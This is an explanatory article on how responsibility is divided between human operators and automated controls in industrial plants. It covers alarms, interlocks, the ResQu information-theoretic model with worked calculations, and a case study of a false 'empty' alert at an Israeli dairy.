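# Perceived and Calculated Responsibility in Automated Industrial Control

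## Automated plants, their operators and the meanings of responsibility

In most large factories, refineries and power stations, equipment and software run the process from minute to minute while an operator supervises them. When a batch is spoiled or someone is injured, managers and investigators have to decide how much responsibility lies with the operator and how much with the control system. Researchers have developed methods for calculating the operator's share, and the results can differ greatly from people's estimates.

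*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a fault at an Israeli cheese factory. An alert in the control room indicates that a milk container is empty and needs washing, so the operator presses the button that starts the wash. But an electrical short has disabled the container's sensor, and the container still holds milk. Detergent runs into the milk, which the dairy will have to throw away. The operator started the wash, but did so because the alert called for it. Whether the operator is responsible depends on what "responsible" means and on how the plant divides the work between person and machine.

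### Control loops, alerts and interlocks

The basic unit of automation in a plant is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of milk leaving a pasteuriser, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, switch or motor) makes the correction, for example by letting in more steam, and the sensor measures again. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards institute, one cycle of a loop takes from milliseconds to minutes. People often cannot sustain that timing, which is one reason plants automate. In the broad sense, an automated controller is all the equipment and software that measure a process, compare it with a target or limit, and either act or raise an alert.

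The industry's alarm standards, which exida's *Alarm Management* explains phrase by phrase, define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that tells the operator of a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition requiring a timely response. Taken strictly, this definition excludes the dairy's "empty" signal, because containers run dry several times a day in normal production. Research on responsibility uses "alert" more loosely, for any signal that classifies a situation as one of two states and so prompts the operator to act or to leave things alone. The principles in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, include a defined response for every alarm and enough time for the operator to carry it out. Control rooms can fall far short of this. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, staff faced a barrage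 of alarms for five hours.

An interlock, by contrast, blocks a dangerous action automatically, without the operator. *Interlock*, an entry in the safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives the example of a switch that stops equipment from running while a hazard exists. A dairy could fit an interlock that prevents washing as long as a level gauge registers liquid in the container. The gauge would have to be separate from the shorted sensor, because an interlock wired to that sensor would let the wash go ahead, as the operator did. The same reasoning applies to safety systems in hazardous plants, which bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST explains that engineers often keep these systems independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure in the controls does not disable the protection too.

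### What is left for the operator

Most of what remains for the person is supervisory control. Müller and Oehm (2018), in *Process industries versus discrete processing*, a review of operators' work in two kinds of plant, describe it as monitoring automated processes and keeping them within limits despite disturbances. (Engineers also use the phrase for a computer that sends set points to lower-level controllers, which is a different matter.)

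An operator's job may be passive on a quiet shift, but operators sometimes know things that the control system cannot detect. Müller and Oehm describe a yoghurt plant where trays kept falling off a conveyor belt. Operators stopped the machines, cleared up and restarted, and seven minutes later the trays fell again. At the shift change, an operator who had seen the problem before wiped the belt with a wet sponge, and the fault did not return during that shift. Dust from the paperboard trays had made the belt slippery, so trays that should have turned 90 degrees turned slightly less and tipped over. The plant had no sensor for dust on the belt because no designer could have guessed that it would need one.

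The operator with the sponge changed the outcome using knowledge that was in nobody's software. The dairy operator who presses the wash button seems to add much less, even though both are "supervising automation". To pin down the difference, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, borrow a scheme from Parasuraman and colleagues that splits the work of any such system into four stages:

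1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying the action out

Designers can automate each stage separately, and to any degree between fully manual and fully automatic. A dial thermometer on a pipe automates only information acquisition. An interlock automates all four stages. In the dairy, the sensor acquires the information, the control system interprets it as "empty", the operator chooses the action, and pumps do the washing.

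The operator's choice is only as independent as the information behind it, and nearly all of that information comes from the sensor that raised the alert, so this stage may matter less than it appears to. The operator does have some other sources of information. They may remember filling the container recently, or they can leave the control room for fifteen minutes, climb a ladder and look inside. How much the operator contributes depends largely on how informative these sources are compared with the sensor.

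Safety engineering sometimes gives the operator's choice a formal place in the design. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the parts of an alarm function that guards against a major accident: the sensors, the device that sounds the alarm, the operator's response, and the valves or other equipment that carry out the response. In the more demanding class of these functions, the whole chain has to cut the risk by more than a factor of ten. If the operator does nothing, the risk reduction does not happen. A person in an automated chain can therefore matter a great deal, depending on the chain.

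### Four meanings of responsibility

*Hart on Responsibility* recounts how the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of "responsible" by telling a story about a drunken sea captain in which the word's meaning keeps changing. Douer and Meyer use four senses, which overlap with Hart's: role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

Role responsibility covers the duties that an organisation assigns to a person and that the person must answer for. An operator whose job is to respond to every high-level alarm on a storage tank has role responsibility for that tank, even on shifts when no alarm sounds.

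Causal responsibility is how much someone or something contributed to an outcome. Suppose a technician leaves a temperature probe loose and the pasteuriser under-heats a batch. The technician contributed to the bad batch, although running the pasteuriser was someone else's job. The loose probe also contributed, though no one would blame it.

Legal responsibility, or liability, determines who must pay or face a penalty. If a chemical tank overflows because nobody had tested its alarm for years, a court may hold the company that ran the site liable rather than the operator on shift. For this reason, British safety guidance refers to "duty holders", whose obligations come from statutes such as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Liability typically requires fault as well as causation. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's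 *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises, the act must have caused the harm and made harm unduly likely through intention or negligence, and the harm must be of the kind that the act made likely.

Moral responsibility concerns blame and praise. A current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions for it: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, some knowledge of the possible consequences, and the freedom to act otherwise. An operator who mutes an alarm for some quiet, knowing what it signals, meets all three. A trainee who mutes the same alarm because nobody has explained it fails the knowledge condition, and most people would blame the trainee less, or blame whoever did the training.

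A person can be responsible for an incident in some of these senses but not others. The dairy operator plainly had the role, and plainly helped cause the loss by pressing the button. Moral blame is much harder to justify, since the operator had little reason to doubt the alert.

### Full duty, little influence

Douer and Meyer focus mainly on the gap between role and causal responsibility, and they describe several ways it can arise. An operator may have a duty without the authority to fulfil it, as when he or she is responsible for the level in a tank but needs a manager's permission to stop the pump that fills it. Researchers call this a responsibility-authority double bind. An operator may also have the authority but work with displays and software so opaque that he or she cannot tell when to use it.

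The dairy has neither problem. Its operators have real authority to doubt any alert and go and check. But false alerts are so rare there that an operator who wants to keep losses down should obey every alert, even with a hunch that it is wrong. Douer and colleagues therefore put the operator's share of responsibility at zero.

On paper, the operator chooses the correct response to every fault, with help from a shift supervisor, and a wrong choice can be expensive. Douer and Meyer warn that people in such posts can become "moral crumple zones", taking the moral and legal impact when the system fails, much as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash.

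### Calculated share, measured share and perceived responsibility

Causal responsibility is the easiest of the four senses to quantify. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model at Tel Aviv University to measure how much uncertainty about the operator's action remains once the automation's output is known. The result ranges from 0, when the output fully determines the operator's action, to 1, when the operator acts independently of it.

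Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to run together:

| Quantity | Name in the research papers | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated share | theoretical or objective responsibility | the ResQu formula, applied to an ideal operator who makes the best possible use of the automation |
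| Measured share | measured responsibility | the same formula, applied to what real operators did |
| Perceived responsibility | subjective responsibility | somebody's judgement, usually a rating on a scale |

A dairy operator who distrusts the sensors might, for no particular reason, look inside about half of the containers that the system reports as empty. The calculated share of responsibility for the job would still be zero. This operator's measured share would be well above zero, because nobody could tell from an alert what the operator would do next. The operator's manager, asked after a bad week, might rate the operator's responsibility at 100%. All three figures can be correct on their own terms. The higher measured share doesn't reflect better work, since almost every check delays production and finds an empty container.

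A calculated share of responsibility is "objective" in the sense that anyone who accepts the model and its inputs will get the same number, but it does not establish who was to blame. The calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows all the relevant probabilities and how well the automation performs, and that these conditions stay the same over time. It also depends on judgements about cost. If the dairy had valued a container of spoiled milk at a hundred times the figure it gave, and the probabilities were unchanged, an operator who believed the container was still full should have gone to check, and the calculated share would have been above zero.

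The choice of question matters at least as much as the inputs. ResQu describes a job over the long run, including events that go well, while an investigator usually examines one event. If the investigator asks whether the milk would have survived had this operator not pressed the button, the answer is yes, and the operator looks decisive. If the question is how much the operator's own judgement should shape the response to alerts over a year, the answer is not at all. Each answer rests on a defensible model of causal contribution, but they support opposite conclusions about the same button press.

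### More than two candidates

So far the choice has been between a person and a machine, but a controller is the work of other people. Someone at the dairy or its supplier decided that a single sensor would be enough. Someone also decided when maintenance staff would inspect the sensors and how many people would run the control room during the morning rush. NIST holds senior executives, up to the chief executive or chief operating officer, completely accountable for any safety incident or equipment damage that a cyber incident causes, even though they may never have entered the control room.

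When people rate how responsible each party is for a loss, their ratings need not add up to 100%. Douer and colleagues asked employees of the dairy to rate only the operator, from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible" for the losses. Someone who answered 100% could consistently have given the maintenance department 100% as well, on the view that either of them could have prevented the losses. Some legal systems, by contrast, treat responsibility as a fixed total. Under the doctrine of comparative responsibility in tort law, a court divides the fault among the parties.

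The ResQu figure measures only the part of the action that the operator's contribution alone explains. The automation's output already predicts the rest, and the model doesn't divide blame for that remainder among the sensor, its designers, the maintenance staff and the managers either. A rating of 100% and a calculated share of zero therefore show a real disagreement about the operator, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret than the percentages suggest because they are on different scales.

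## Calculating the operator's share across many decisions

The ResQu model describes a whole job, so it needs a record of many decisions, or at least good estimates of how often each kind occurs. It uses how often the automation gives each indication and how often the operator acts after each one. From these frequencies, it calculates the proportion of the uncertainty about the operator's actions that remains once the indications are known.

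### Entropy and conditional entropy

In information theory, the measure of unpredictability is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits, because someone who always bets on heads will seldom lose, and a two-headed coin has none. The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by its base-2 logarithm, adds the products and reverses the sign:

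H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. It equals the average of the entropies of X for each value of Y, weighted by how often that value occurs. If an operator opens a valve after every alert and at no other time, anyone who knows whether the alert sounded also knows what the operator did, so the conditional entropy is zero. If the operator's actions are unrelated to the alerts, knowing whether the alert sounded doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so H(X|Y) equals H(X).

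### The formula

In its general form, the model takes account of everything the automation contributes: its measurements, its analysis and the action it selects. Many control rooms need only a simpler version, in which the automation gives one of two indications and the plant always carries out the operator's choice. With Y for the indication and X for the operator's action, Douer and Meyer define the operator's share as

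Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the indication and the action together. Subtracting H(Y), the uncertainty about the indication, leaves H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the indication is known. The ratio equals one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

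Suppose that a cooling system raises an alert on 20% of the occasions when its operator has a decision to make. The operator opens the cooling valve after 90% of alerts and in 5% of quiet periods. Out of all occasions, that gives:

| | Opens valve | Leaves it shut | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Quiet | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Total | 22% | 78% | 100% |

Someone who can't see the alerts faces a 22/78 split, which has an entropy of about 0.76 bits. Someone who can see them faces a 90/10 split after an alert (0.47 bits) and a 5/95 split in a quiet period (0.29 bits). Weighted by 20% and 80%, these entropies average about 0.32 bits. The operator's share is 0.32 divided by 0.76, or about 42%. The joint-entropy version gives the same answer because H(X,Y) is 1.04 bits and H(Y) is 0.72, a difference of 0.32.

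The founding paper is the better source for the formula, because Douer and Meyer's later laboratory paper and the dairy paper by Douer and colleagues both print the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). That is the uncertainty about the alert once the action is known, but the numerator should be the uncertainty about the action once the alert is known. The misprinted version would give 37% in the valve example. For an operator who opened the valve at random on 5% of occasions, it would give about 250%, although the share cannot exceed 100%.

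### What an ideal operator would do

The 42% in the valve example is a measured share because it came from the operator's observed habits. A calculated share is based on what an ideal operator would do, which Douer and Meyer work out using signal detection theory. The theory applies to any detector, human or mechanical, that sorts ambiguous evidence into two classes.

In the quality-control task, 40% of a factory's items are defective. Defective items tend to be longer than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The detector's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average defective item and the average sound item as the detector perceives them. At a d′ of 0, the detector can't tell them apart. At a d′ of 1, a detector with its cutoff midway between the averages catches 69% of the defects and wrongly flags 31% of the sound items. At 2.3, it catches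 87% and wrongly flags 13%.

The line need not be midway. Its best position depends on how common defects are and on what each kind of result is worth. The theory expresses this as a response threshold, β: the detector should reject an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a defective item as from a sound one. The best value is

β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(V_TN − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FN)]

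where P is the proportion of defects and the V terms are the payoffs for passing a sound item (TN), rejecting a sound item (FP), rejecting a defective one (TP) and passing a defective one (FN). In the quality-control task, a correct decision earns one point, rejecting a sound item costs one and passing a defective item costs two. β then comes to 1.5 × 2/3, which is exactly 1.

If a human inspector with a d′ of 1 uses a device with a d′ of 2.3, and both have the same payoffs, the probability of a defect rises from 40% to 82% when the device flags an item and falls to 9% when it doesn't. An ideal inspector replaces P in the formula with these new probabilities, which gives a threshold of about 0.14 for flagged items and about 7 for the rest. The inspector therefore accepts a flagged item only if it looks very sound. They reject about 98% of the flagged items and about 1% of the others, regardless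 of how they would have judged them without the device, and the calculated share is 12%.

### How ability and preferences change the share

For the four combinations of a weaker and a stronger inspector with a weaker and a stronger device, Douer and Meyer calculate these shares:

| | Device d′ = 1 | Device d′ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector d′ = 1 | 69% | 12% |
| Inspector d′ = 2.3 | 87% | 47% |

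The pattern follows from the model's first proposition, that the operator's share falls as the automation becomes more sensitive and rises as the operator becomes more sensitive. Each indication from a more sensitive device shifts the probabilities further, which moves the two thresholds apart until the indication nearly determines the action. A more sensitive operator has better evidence of their own, so the two thresholds move closer together and the indication matters less.

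According to the second proposition, when the operator and the automation have the same payoffs, the operator's share approaches 0% as the automation's sensitivity (d′) becomes many times the operator's, and approaches 100% as it becomes a tiny fraction of the operator's. Douer and Meyer calculated shares for d′ values from 0.6 to 3, using the example of a weapon system whose operator decides whether to engage each target. The share fell below 20% once the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and was close to zero once it was more than three times as sensitive.

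If two detectors make unrelated observations, the best sensitivity (d′) they can reach together is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. An operator with a d′ of 1 and a device with a d′ of 3 can reach at most 3.16, so the operator can add only 0.16 to the device's sensitivity.

When the operator and the device are equally able, the operator's share of responsibility depends on how good both are. It is 40–60% when both are highly sensitive and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor device hardly helps even a poor operator, who has to rely on their own judgement. A high share therefore does not mean that the operator is skilled or that the system is good.

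Differences in preference can matter as much as differences in ability. Suppose the designers of the device with a d′ of 2.3 set its threshold at 0.03 instead of 1 because they are very worried about missing defects. The device now catches 99.6% of defects but also flags 65% of the sound items, so only about half of the flagged items are defective and the inspector has to sort them. The inspector's calculated share rises from 12% to 73%, although neither party's sensitivity has changed. (The misprinted formula would give 48% here, so the error seems to be confined to the printed equations.) In the weapon example, where the device was three times as sensitive as the operator, a more than tenfold difference between their thresholds raised the share from under 10% to 40–50%. The effect disappears when the operator is much better at detection than the device, because the operator then mostly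 disregards the device anyway.

So a plant could raise its operators' share simply by making an alarm oversensitive. Few managers would call that giving them more responsibility.

### Slips, contrarians and people who always act

The formula measures whether the indication predicts the action, and it is blind to whether the action was any good. Some odd results follow.

An operator who means to follow every alert but slips one time in twenty will miss 5% of alerts and open the valve in 5% of quiet periods. With alerts on 20% of occasions, this operator's measured share is 37%, all of it due to mistakes. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100%. The measured share doesn't distinguish private knowledge from carelessness. The calculated share avoids this problem because it assumes an ideal operator, who makes no slips. Machine faults can also inflate the measured share. Douer and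 Meyer assume that the system has no internal noise. If a faulty relay lost some of the operator's commands at random, a share measured from the valve's movements would include those failures in the operator's contribution.

This seems less perverse if "contribution" implies no praise. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes three trains, each of which waits for the one before. The second train's intrinsic contribution to the third train's lateness is the delay it adds to what it inherited from the first. That added delay is unwanted, but it comes from the second train in the same sense that an operator's slips come from the operator.

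Suppose an operator always does the opposite of what the alert calls for, opening the valve when the system is quiet and leaving it shut when the alert sounds. The alert predicts this operator's actions perfectly, so the share is zero, just as it is for an operator who always complies. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) explains a score of zero by saying that the same outcomes would occur without the human. That is true of the compliant operator, whom the plant could replace with a wire from the alert to the valve, but not of the operator who does the opposite, because the wire would have prevented all of that operator's errors. An optimal operator would never behave this way when the alerts are informative, so the problem affects only the measured share, which could in principle be zero for a saboteur.

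The share is undefined for an operator who always acts, whatever the indication. The actions have no entropy, so the formula divides zero by zero. Janzing and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble with constant behaviour. A large average train delay is a fault in the timetable, whereas large variation points to a problem in running the train, and measures built on uncertainty pick up only the variation. In a plant, the choice of data can cause this problem. If an operator responds to every alert and does nothing in quiet periods, the share is zero when the record includes those periods, as in the dairy calculation. If the analyst counts only the alerts, the record shows the same action every time, and the share is undefined.

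### Why the rest is not the machine's share

If the operator's share is 42%, the remaining 58% measures how well the indication predicts the action. An indication can predict an action without causing it, so the 58% is not necessarily the machine's share. Douer and Meyer encourage reading it that way when they write of dividing causal responsibility between the operator and the machine.

Suppose a perfect inspector does the quality-control task without ever looking at the device, which has a d′ of 2.3 and keeps flagging items in another room. The device's flags still predict much of what the inspector does because both respond to the same defects. Unplugging the device would change none of the inspector's decisions, yet the formula gives the inspector only 55%, and the other 45% looks like the device's share. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) explain in *Quantifying causal influences*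 that two variables can share information with no causal link from one to the other when both depend on a common cause. Here the common cause is the condition of the item.

The same example exposes a gap in the second proposition, whose proof treats a far superior operator's actions as independent of the automation's indications. That holds if the automation is close to useless. But if the automation is good and the operator is better, both will usually be right, so the operator's actions will usually match the indications. Even a perfect inspector's share would be only 55% with the stronger device and 89% with the weaker one.

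An operator who independently reaches the same answer as the machine therefore gets little credit for it. If both are perfect, the operator gets none, just like someone who presses the button without thinking. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues distinguish what someone adds from what they could have changed, using the example of three authors who write a document in turn. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section he or she wrote. The third author could have changed the most, because he or she saw the first two sections and could have corrected them. An operator who merely passes on the machine's answer is like an author who adds no section, and makes no intrinsic contribution but has considerable power to intervene. A perfect operator who judges independently also makes no intrinsic contribution on this account, but the credit goes to the state of the process, and none goes to the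 machine, which the operator never consulted.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) divides the information that two sources carry about something into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundant information), and what emerges only from combining them (synergistic information). If the sources are the alert and the operator's own observations, and together they determine the operator's action, then the operator's ResQu share consists of the information that only the operator's observations provide plus all the synergistic information. Because of how the formula is built, the machine's share consists of what only the alert provides plus all the redundant information.

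The same method gives the machine's share if we hold the operator's observations fixed and measure what the alert adds. The two shares need not add up to 100%. When the operator and the machine both observe the process perfectly, each has a share of zero. Suppose instead that the operator calls a technician whenever the alert and their own reading disagree, and that the two are unrelated and each as likely to be positive as negative. Each share is then 100%, because neither source alone predicts the call.

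Splitting the redundant part fairly would also require choosing a definition of redundancy. Researchers have several, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the principles behind them are incompatible. Redundant knowledge is still useful because it makes a system robust. An operator who can reach the right answer unaided is valuable when the sensor fails.

Other measures avoid this asymmetry. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) contrasts the information-theoretic model with its own metric, which treats humans and automation alike and applies to agents moving through a shared space.

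### Assumptions and the authors' replies

The model assumes stable conditions, so that a long record of the system is representative of it. A trainee who is learning when to doubt an alarm violates this assumption, as does an operator who tires towards the end of a shift. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it stabilizes. In their 2023 paper, they add that analysts can often restrict the calculation to periods when conditions were stable. Where neither is possible, they advise treating the figures with caution.

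The calculated share assumes a perfectly informed, rational operator, which the authors present as a best case. Designers can change this assumption, for example by calculating the share for an operator who underrates the automation. They don't always need exact sensitivities, because a rough ratio of the automation's d′ to the operator's is often enough to place the share within a narrow range.

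The calculation also assumes that the operator and the automation make separate observations, related only because both depend on the state of the process. This assumption could easily fail in a control room. If the operator's trend display uses the same transmitter as the alarm, the operator's evidence repeats the alarm's errors. The operator can then add less than their d′ implies, and a share calculated from that d′ will usually be too high.

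The model does not account for time. An operator who must approve an action before it goes ahead and one who can only veto an action already under way have the same calculated share of responsibility because they receive the same information. But if each had ten seconds to decide and responded too late, the action would go through only in the veto case. Douer and Meyer say future work should address this by measuring how fast information flows and how much of it a person can handle.

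They generally handle uncertain inputs with sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how much the share moves. In the valve example, the share would fall from 42% to 23% if the operator opened the valve in 1% of quiet periods instead of 5%. It would rise to 82% if alerts came on 2% of occasions instead of 20% and the operator's habits stayed the same. The share also depends on how long a quiet period is. If each one were divided into ten shorter ones, the same four valve openings would fall among 800 quiet periods instead of 80, and the share would drop from 42% to 31%, though the operator had done nothing differently. An analyst who reports a share for a continuous process therefore has to report the length of a quiet period too.

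## One fault in a dairy control room: the calculated share and what five employees said

To calculate an operator's share of responsibility in a working control room, an analyst has to know how often the alerts are wrong, how good the operator's own judgement is and what each kind of mistake costs. In *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, the peer-reviewed version of their dairy study, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2020) calculated the share for the false "empty" alert at the Israeli cheese factory and got zero. They also asked five of the factory's employees how responsible the operator would be in three versions of the event, and most of the answers were far from zero.

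### Why a doubting operator should still press the button

The dairy keeps its milk in 30 containers. Each runs dry about 4.8 times a day, which triggers an alert in the control room that the container needs washing, so the operator receives about 144 true alerts a day. About once a month, a short circuit in a sensor triggers a false alert. The probability that an alert is true, called its positive predictive value, is therefore 0.99975, or 3,999 in 4,000.

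The calculation assumes that the operator's own judgement of whether a container is empty is right 90% of the time. Washing a container that still holds milk costs the dairy 5,040 Israeli shekels (NIS), about 1,500 US dollars at the exchange rate in Douer and Meyer (2022), *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. Going to check a container that turns out to be empty costs 750 NIS because production waits 15 minutes.

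Suppose that an alert sounds and the operator thinks the container is still full. Out of 4,000 alerts, 3,999 are true, and an operator who is wrong 10% of the time will doubt about 400 of them. The operator will also doubt the one false alert, with a probability of 90%. So out of roughly 401 doubts, only 0.9 on average is correct, and the chance that this container really holds milk is about 1 in 445. Obeying the alert has an expected loss of 5,040 NIS multiplied by that chance, or about 11 NIS. Inspecting has an expected loss of about 748 NIS, since the trip will almost certainly be a waste of time. The same arithmetic covers an operator who agrees with the alert and one who has no opinion:

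| Operator's own judgement | Chance that the container holds milk | Expected loss from obeying | Expected loss from inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that it is empty | 1 in 36,000 | 0.14 NIS | 750 NIS |
| No opinion | 1 in 4,000 | 1.26 NIS | 750 NIS |
| Thinks it is still full | 1 in 445 | 11 NIS | 748 NIS |

Inspecting costs about 66 times as much as obeying, even when the operator disagrees with the alert. The best policy is therefore to press the button after every alert, so the operator's calculated share of responsibility is exactly zero.

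The operator gets about 3,900 alerts a month (144 a day for 27 days), one of them false. Inspecting after every alert would cost about 2.9 million NIS a month to save one load of milk worth 5,040 NIS. One person couldn't do it, since 144 fifteen-minute inspections take 36 hours. Inspecting only when in doubt would still mean about 390 needless trips a month, at a cost of about 290,000 NIS, and the operator would miss the false alert one time in ten.

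The alerts already arrive about as fast as an operator can reasonably handle them. According to EEMUA 191, a guide that the control-system maker ABB describes as the worldwide benchmark for alarm management, an operator can realistically deal with a long-term average of about one alarm every ten minutes. The 30 containers alone produce alerts at that rate if the dairy runs day and night, and faster if it closes for part of the day. An operator who thought hard about each one would have little attention left for the rest of the plant.

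### How far the inputs would have to move

The inputs are estimates, and large enough errors in them could change the answer. An inspection would be worthwhile only if whatever made the operator doubtful were about 600 times as likely to occur with a container that was still full as with an empty one. For a judgement that is right 90% of the time, the equivalent ratio is only 9 to 1.

If only one input changes at a time, a doubting operator breaks even on an inspection at these values:

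| Input | Value in the study | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a month | 1 | about 64 |
| Accuracy of the operator's judgement | 90% | 99.8% |
| Cost of washing a full container | 5,040 NIS | about 333,000 NIS |
| Cost of a needless inspection | 750 NIS | about 11 NIS |

Any one of these figures is unlikely to be wrong by that much, but errors in several of them compound. If there are four false alerts a month, the operator is right 98% of the time and each wrong wash costs 15,000 NIS, then an operator who is in doubt should go and look.

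The cost of a wrong wash is probably the easiest input to underestimate. The figure of 5,040 NIS excludes the cost of contaminated milk reaching customers, which does happen in the industry. According to a recall notice from the FDA, the US food regulator, some fat-free milk that the American dairy company Prairie Farms processed in November 2025 may have contained cleaning agents, and shops had already sold about 320 gallons of it. If a recall would cost the Israeli factory 10 million NIS, about one wrong wash in 30 would have to lead to a recall before a doubting operator should inspect. The real proportion is probably much lower, because staff have other chances to notice the mistake. In one scenario the researchers gave the employees, a production worker spots it within about five minutes.

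However, the calculation includes the 750 NIS cost of an inspection only when the container turns out to be empty. If it included that cost for every inspection, the operator would need even stronger evidence, about 700 to 1.

The calculated share of zero also depends on assuming that the operator's evidence is always equally strong. In practice its strength varies, because an operator may vaguely remember filling a container that morning or may have finished filling it a minute ago. If it varied in the way that signal detection theory assumes, an operator who was right 90% of the time would have a d′ of about 2.6, and the evidence would occasionally exceed 600 to 1. An ideal operator would then inspect about five times a year and find milk on one or two of those inspections. The calculated share would be above zero but well under 1%.

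### The telephone

A more serious weakness is that the model gives the operator only two options, to wash the container or to walk over and look inside. An operator could also phone from the control room to ask a shift supervisor or a worker on the floor, who may well know whether anyone has drawn milk from the container.

If a call to the supervisor always settled the question, it would be worth making when an operator was in doubt, as long as it cost less than about 11 NIS. The dairy put the cost of a fifteen-minute delay at 750 NIS, or 50 NIS a minute, so a call that held up production for 14 seconds would cost as much as it saved. If the supervisor could identify only half of the false alerts, the call would have to cost half as much to be worth making. But production may not have to wait for a quick call, in which case asking is clearly the better choice. An operator who was right 90%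 of the time would have about 14 doubts a day to ask about.

How this affects the calculated share depends on what the analyst counts as an action. If a call counts as a separate action, the operator's own judgement now decides between washing and calling. With alerts on a fifth of the occasions, as in the earlier cooling-valve example, the share would be about 12%. If the analyst counts only whether the wash goes ahead, the share stays close to zero, because nearly every call will confirm that the container is empty. The second method seems closer to the model's purpose because it is based on outcomes, but it gives almost no credit to an operator whose calls save a container of milk most months.

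### What the operator knew that day

The 90% is an average over all of the operator's judgements, and 0.99975 is an average over all 30 containers. An investigator examines one alert, one container and one operator, who may have known much more than usual.

A few ordinary facts can together provide evidence of 600 to 1. Three unrelated clues, each favouring "still full" by 9 to 1, together favour it by 729 to 1. An operator might remember filling the container, see from the production schedule that nobody was due to draw milk from it, and hear from a colleague that the cheese vats were still waiting. Or the same sensor might have given a false alert the day before and not yet been repaired, in which case the average reliability of the dairy's sensors would be the wrong figure to use. An operator who ignored this evidence and pressed the button would have made a mistake, even in a job with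 a calculated share of zero.

Douer and Meyer accept this limit in their 2023 paper. They explain that nobody can calculate the average share for a single past event, which gives only one value of each variable, and they propose other measures for such cases. A calculated share of zero for the job is therefore good evidence that obeying is a sensible rule. It is weaker evidence about any particular operator who obeyed, but an investigator can still use it to judge how unusual that operator's information would have to be.

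### The sensor's owners

The ResQu figure leaves out the people who design and maintain the sensors, although, going by the dairy's figures, they could do far more about the fault than the operator. One wrong wash a month costs about 60,000 NIS a year. Adding a second sensor to each container would pay for itself within a year if it prevented every wrong wash and cost less than about 2,000 NIS per container. Having the operator inspect every doubtful container would cost the dairy about 3.5 million NIS a year in delays.

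In the United States, regulations take part of the decision away from the operator. Purdue Extension's *Item 15p. Protection from Contamination* (2013) sets out the rule for plants that handle Grade "A" milk. During processing, a plant must keep the pipes and equipment that hold milk separate from those that carry cleaning solution. It can physically disconnect them, or it can install two automatic valves with an opening to the air between them, so that anything leaking past one valve drains away before it reaches the other. The valves must signal electronically when they aren't properly closed, and the cleaning system normally cannot start until they are. The rule forbids manual overrides and requires the plant to secure the controls against unauthorised changes.

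Like an interlock, such a system could still have allowed this wash if it relied on the shorted sensor. But under the rule, keeping detergent out of milk is mainly the job of equipment and the people who design it, whereas the Israeli dairy left the last check to its operator.

### Three scenarios and five employees

The researchers described three incidents to a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, the chief financial officer (CFO), the quality assurance manager and a production-line worker. Each employee rated how responsible the operator in the story was for the loss and explained the rating.

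In the most expensive incident, the operator obeys a false alert and washes a container that still holds milk, which costs the dairy 10,000 NIS.

Another incident takes place towards the end of an afternoon shift. The operator remembers filling the container some hours earlier and reasons that it should be empty by now. Tired after a busy day, the operator starts the wash. About five minutes later, a production worker rushes into the control room to say that the wash was a mistake and production has to stop. The container held about 400 litres of milk, worth 2,000 NIS.

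The remaining incident involves a true alert. During a busy morning, the operator is temporarily alone in the control room when an alert reports that a container is empty. He thinks he filled it only two hours ago, so he suspects a false alert and goes to the storage area to check. He finds the container empty, returns and starts the wash. The fifteen-minute delay costs 750 NIS.

| Employee | Obeyed the alert, 10,000 NIS lost | Obeyed the alert, 2,000 NIS lost | Inspected, 750 NIS lost |
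|---|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Low responsibility | Low responsibility | Low responsibility |
| Quality assurance manager | Full responsibility | Partial responsibility | Low responsibility |
| Shift supervisor | Full responsibility | Partial responsibility | Responsible for the delay |
| CFO | Full responsibility | Partial responsibility | Responsible for the delay |
| Production-line worker | Full responsibility | Full responsibility | Responsible for the delay |

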